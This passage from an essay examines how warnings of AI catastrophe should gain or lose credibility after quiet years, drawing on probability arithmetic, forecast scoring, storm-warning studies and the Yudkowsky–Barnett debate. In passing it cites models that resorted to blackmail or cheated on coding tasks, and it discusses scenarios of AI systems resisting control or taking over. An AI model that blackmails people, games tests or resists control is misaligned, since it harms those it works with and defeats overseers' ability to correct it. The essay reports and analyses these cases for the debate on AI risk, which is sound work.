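| 80% within three years | 36.9% | 16.7% |

Almost nine quiet decades would count against the 10% claim as much as three quiet years would count against the 60% claim. Hubinger's estimate is close to the second row, and Christiano's "high risk" could be any of the last three. Jacob Coxon gave a date but no odds when he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, so a quiet 2030 wouldn't contradict that claim.

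The result hardly depends on the rival's extreme forecast of no risk. If the rival had instead put the three-year risk at 10%, belief in the 60% forecaster would still fall to 31%.

The assumption that the risk is spread evenly matters more. AI systems are becoming more capable, so a forecaster may expect most of the danger at the end. Suppose the claim is 5% in the first year, 15% in the second if the first is quiet, and about 50% in the third if the first two are quiet. The total is still 60%, but two quiet years now lower belief in the forecaster only to 45%, instead of the 35% that an even risk would give. The listener should also be more frightened than at the start, because the chance of catastrophe in the coming year, allowing for doubt about the forecaster, has risen from 2.5% to more than 20%. After two calm years, people could therefore read the same forecast correctly and still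 disagree about whether the worriers were wrong or the danger is greater than ever.

This also gives a forecaster an easy way out, which is to move the date. *Consider chilling out in 2028* predicts that people that year will say timelines have turned out a little longer but human-level AI is still just around the corner. The post compares this to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. It proposes choosing a date in advance, like an investor's stop-loss order, for calming down if the warnings are still the same by then.

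Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* asks by what date Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known predictor of AI catastrophe, would admit he was wrong. It compares him with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who warned of overpopulation and later said he had been wrong only about the dates.

If a forecaster claims a 60% chance of catastrophe within three years, and renews the claim each time nothing happens, a listener's confidence in the forecaster should fall steadily. A listener who starts at 50%, and thinks the alternative is that there is no risk, should drop to 29% after three quiet years, 14% after six and 6% after nine. A forecaster who claims 10% per decade can't name a date by which quiet years would discredit the claim, and the listener should lose confidence much more slowly.

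Survival can count against a prediction of extinction, even though nobody would be there to see the prediction come true. Although a surgical patient can only observe waking up, one who wakes after being given a 60% chance of never doing so has a reason to doubt the surgeon's figure. This problem doesn't arise for warnings of takeovers or large cyberattacks, because some people would survive to check.

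Vague warnings avoid these losses, but they also gain little credibility when they prove right. Suppose the rival view puts the three-year risk at 1%, and a catastrophe happens within that time. Relative to that view, the odds that the forecaster who said 60% is right rise sixtyfold, while the odds for one who said 10% per decade roughly triple. Someone who said "some day" gains almost nothing. Vague warnings are also less useful beforehand, because an official needs a probability to apply the cost-loss rule.

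Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, bring a related charge against Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They say that if a theory makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems, and none about earlier ones, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". (They run a company, Mechanize, whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world, so they have a motive too.)

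Yudkowsky and Soares offer present-day evidence, such as models that resorted to blackmail or cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and his coauthors reply that these are human failings, while Yudkowsky and Soares predict alien ones. One reader of the essay objected that the dangerous behavior may appear only in very capable systems. If so, quiet years with weaker systems are weak evidence against the warnings, but the people who warn will also struggle to show in time that they are right.

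These figures all follow from the assumptions, but whether real listeners would behave this way is speculative. In the laboratory, participants in the UK experiment on extreme weather reacted far too little to errors, while LeClerc's students gave up on sound advice almost at once.

### What past false alarms prove about the next one

Critics of AI warnings often cite older fears that came to nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares cite dangers that people played down, such as leaded petrol and Chornobyl. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) responds with failed predictions of disaster, from Malthus on population to the Y2K computer bug.

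Lists of failed prophecies and lists of ignored warnings both prove little, because anyone who looks for either will find examples whether or not AI is dangerous. The share of comparable warnings that came true would be a useful figure, but people would disagree about which warnings are comparable and how to score them. Y2K, for example, may belong with the disasters that protective action prevented, because programmers spent years correcting dates in old software before 2000.

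A narrower argument is that every prediction of human extinction so far has been wrong. *Memetic Judo #1*, a post on how to answer people who call AI researchers doomsday prophets, concedes that this is a technically valid induction but considers it weak. One reason it is weak, given in *The credibility of apocalyptic claims*, is that no one can ever look back on a human extinction. Any past extinction forecast we can read about must therefore have failed or still be open, however good the forecasters were.

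People can also build a good track record without ever checking for danger. In *Rock is Strong*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses another writer's thought experiment about a night guard in a building that almost never gets robbed. The guard learns to ignore every noise and is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" painted on it would do the job equally well.

The argument is stronger when the danger is a disaster. If an island's volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year, an adviser who always says it won't erupt has a 97% chance of getting through a 30-year career without a mistake. An adviser who studies the lava and raises an alarm every few years will have many false alarms, but is the only one of the two who could save anyone. If the ruler promotes advisers for accuracy, those who never raise an alarm will advance.

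Mowshowitz thinks the rock deserves more respect. It would help a nervous guard who thought every noise was 50% likely to be a burglar, and a sensible guard would still ignore the rock if he heard someone shout "thief". He also argues that a futurist who always predicts no change will do badly once somebody keeps score, because things occasionally do change.

Whether AI warnings lose credibility after mild outcomes depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. If 1% of feared events occur, someone who always says 0% scores 0.0100 and someone who always says 1% scores 0.0099, so the Brier score barely separates them. A logarithmic score penalizes forecasters more the less probability they gave to what happened, and the penalty is infinite for saying 0% before an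 event that occurs. People who want to reward good warnings about rare disasters should prefer the logarithmic score.

All this shows that false alarms are weak evidence about the danger. They can still be good evidence about the person who raised them. Ben Garfinkel makes that case in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), which he wrote after Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. He collected earlier predictions:

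- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he thought that his own small team could build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In 2008 he expected a few people with a deep insight and little computing power to set off an explosion in machine intelligence. Progress since then has relied on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

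Garfinkel acknowledges that he picked the bad predictions and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. He thinks the selection is fair because Yudkowsky often draws attention to his successes and, as far as Garfinkel knows, has never publicly taken these misses into account. He concludes that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel still takes the danger seriously and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few percent.

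The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that most people with clean records have never made a big claim. He would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and take his ideas more seriously than almost anyone else's. Another commenter answered that the exact probability matters to people who have to spend money. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, work to prevent an extinction-level pandemic is worth about a ten-thousandth of its usual value, because hardly anyone would live to benefit. If the risk is below 50%, the work keeps more than half its value.

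Garfinkel has the stronger case for his intended reader, someone who can't judge the arguments and must decide how far to trust the person making them. The forecaster's record is a large part of that reader's evidence, though someone who can follow the arguments needs it less. As The Guardian's reviewer remarks, a serial doom-monger can "still be right". A failed forecast about nanotechnology is almost no evidence about AI, just as Iben Browning's failed earthquake prediction was no evidence about the New Madrid fault.

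Grace wants people to keep detailed records of predictions and score them. She points out that people who warn of unlikely disasters will usually see nothing happen even if they are right, but that shouldn't excuse an unlimited number of alarms. By the same arithmetic, one quiet outcome after a 10% warning should barely lower belief in the forecaster, but ten unrelated 10% warnings with no disaster should lower it from 50% to 26%, and thirty should lower it to 4%. Warnings about AI are seldom unrelated, though, since most of them assume that capable systems will be hard to control. Ten of them may amount to only two or three separate tests.

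### What would cost AI warnings their credibility

A confident claim with a date is the most obvious risk. Arithmetically, it should lose more credibility than a hedged claim when it fails. Laboratory work suggests that people do react to forecasts this way, since trust fell less after errors when the forecast included a numerical probability. People plausibly react to AI warnings the same way, but hedging may not help much because journalists have tended to drop the hedges.

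Warnings should also lose credibility when people act on them at great expense and the action proves needless. The storm evidence for this is fairly weak. Unnecessary hurricane evacuations seem to have put few people off evacuating again, though Rita's traffic jams may have deterred more. A needless response to an AI warning could plausibly do more harm to credibility, because a company that halted a project for a year would have to answer to its investors. But the labs ignored the 2023 call for a pause, so few AI warnings have yet cost anyone much.

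A mistake that looks careless or self-serving hurts credibility more than an honest one. Israelis tolerated false earthquake alerts less than false missile alerts, and after repeated faults few people in Carnation believed the town's siren. Both cases have other possible explanations, so this inference is plausible but not proven. An exaggerated AI warning from a company about to sell shares would look much worse than the same warning from a university researcher.

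Lost credibility is harder to repair when the people who issued a warning don't address its failure. Drivers forgave a false alarm more easily when they could recognize its cause. This supports the general point, although nobody has shown that an explanation restores response to storm warnings. In the AI debate, Garfinkel gives Yudkowsky's failure to address his misses as one reason for trusting him less. That is one reader's reaction, but it is a direct report of a warning losing credibility this way.

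Finally, a company or government could present a near miss as proof that its defenses hold. In the experiments on hurricanes and cruises, which used hypothetical scenarios, people who saw an escape as a sign of resilience took more risks afterwards. If a lab releases a model that many people feared and nothing terrible happens, the lab can say that its safeguards worked, and the next person to raise an alarm will have to argue against that record.

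A central dispute about AI is how much its safety record so far is worth. Barnett and colleagues argue that developers make AI safer the way engineers made cars and planes safer, by releasing versions, finding faults and fixing them, and that models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that every earlier model was too weak to win a conflict with humanity, and that the defenses must work the first time one is strong enough. On their view, a clean record is like that of a sea wall that has only met small waves. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which systems can resist control in some situations but not others, which would test the defenses gradually. If they are right, quiet years are evidence of safety, and a warning that ignores them deserves to lose credibility.

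These conditions would damage credibility most if they occurred together. For example, a company could announce that a catastrophe is probable within a year unless governments restrict its rivals' models. Governments could then impose the restrictions at great expense while the company sold its own model and listed its shares. If the year passed quietly, the company could take credit and never say whether the danger had been real. No study has tested such a case, but it involves dishonesty, which is why the villagers in the fable stopped coming.

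### What should preserve it

Warnings should keep their credibility best when they state the odds, the period and the signs to expect along the way. A forecaster who expects an AI takeover in ten years could say what they expect weaker systems to be doing in three. Listeners could then gain or lose confidence before the final date, and a warning would be harder to dismiss as a sales pitch if several of its early predictions had come true. Laboratory evidence supports stating the odds, while the value of intermediate signs is only plausible.

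Warnings also keep more credibility after a mild outcome if the action they call for is inexpensive or has lasting benefits. A software flaw that a company fixes because of a warning about AI hackers stays fixed whether or not the hackers come, just as water heaters strapped to walls before Browning's predicted earthquake stayed secured when it didn't happen. People who ask for safety tests or better security would plausibly lose less credibility from a mild outcome than people who ask for a complete halt, but that is no argument against a halt if the danger is real.

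Independent evaluators can check an AI company's warning without sharing its commercial motive. The British government's AI Security Institute and Epoch AI both examined Claude Mythos Preview and partly agreed with Anthropic. Neither would have had a product to defend if the model had proved harmless. They are the closest thing AI has to a weather service, though neither has a long public record of warnings that people can check for accuracy. The idea that their agreement would persuade a public that already distrusts the industry is speculative.

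After a mild outcome, the people who gave the warning should say whether there was no threat, whether luck prevented harm, or whether precautions worked. A company that credits its safeguards could publish how many dangerous requests they stopped and what the model does without them, which would be like looking at a similar house without storm shutters. A company that can't tell which explanation is right should say so. Studies of near misses suggest that people who hear how close the harm came will at least not grow more complacent.

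Americans are still worried about AI. In a Quinnipiac survey in September 2026, three and a half years after the pause letter, 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. In October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026). Both surveys followed weeks of alarming news, though, so people may have been more worried than usual, just as they are most attentive to tornadoes in the month after one.

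The storm record suggests that withholding warnings can damage credibility too. After forecasters apparently became stricter about issuing warnings in 2012, many more tornadoes struck without one, and missed events reduce trust, as false alarms do. A researcher who kept quiet about a 10% risk would likewise lose credibility if the warning turned out to be needed. Some people still conclude that researchers should protect their credibility by warning only about the clearest dangers. One reader of Grace's essay defends this as a valid reason for silence while people overreact to failed warnings, although the same reader would rather persuade them to stop overreacting.
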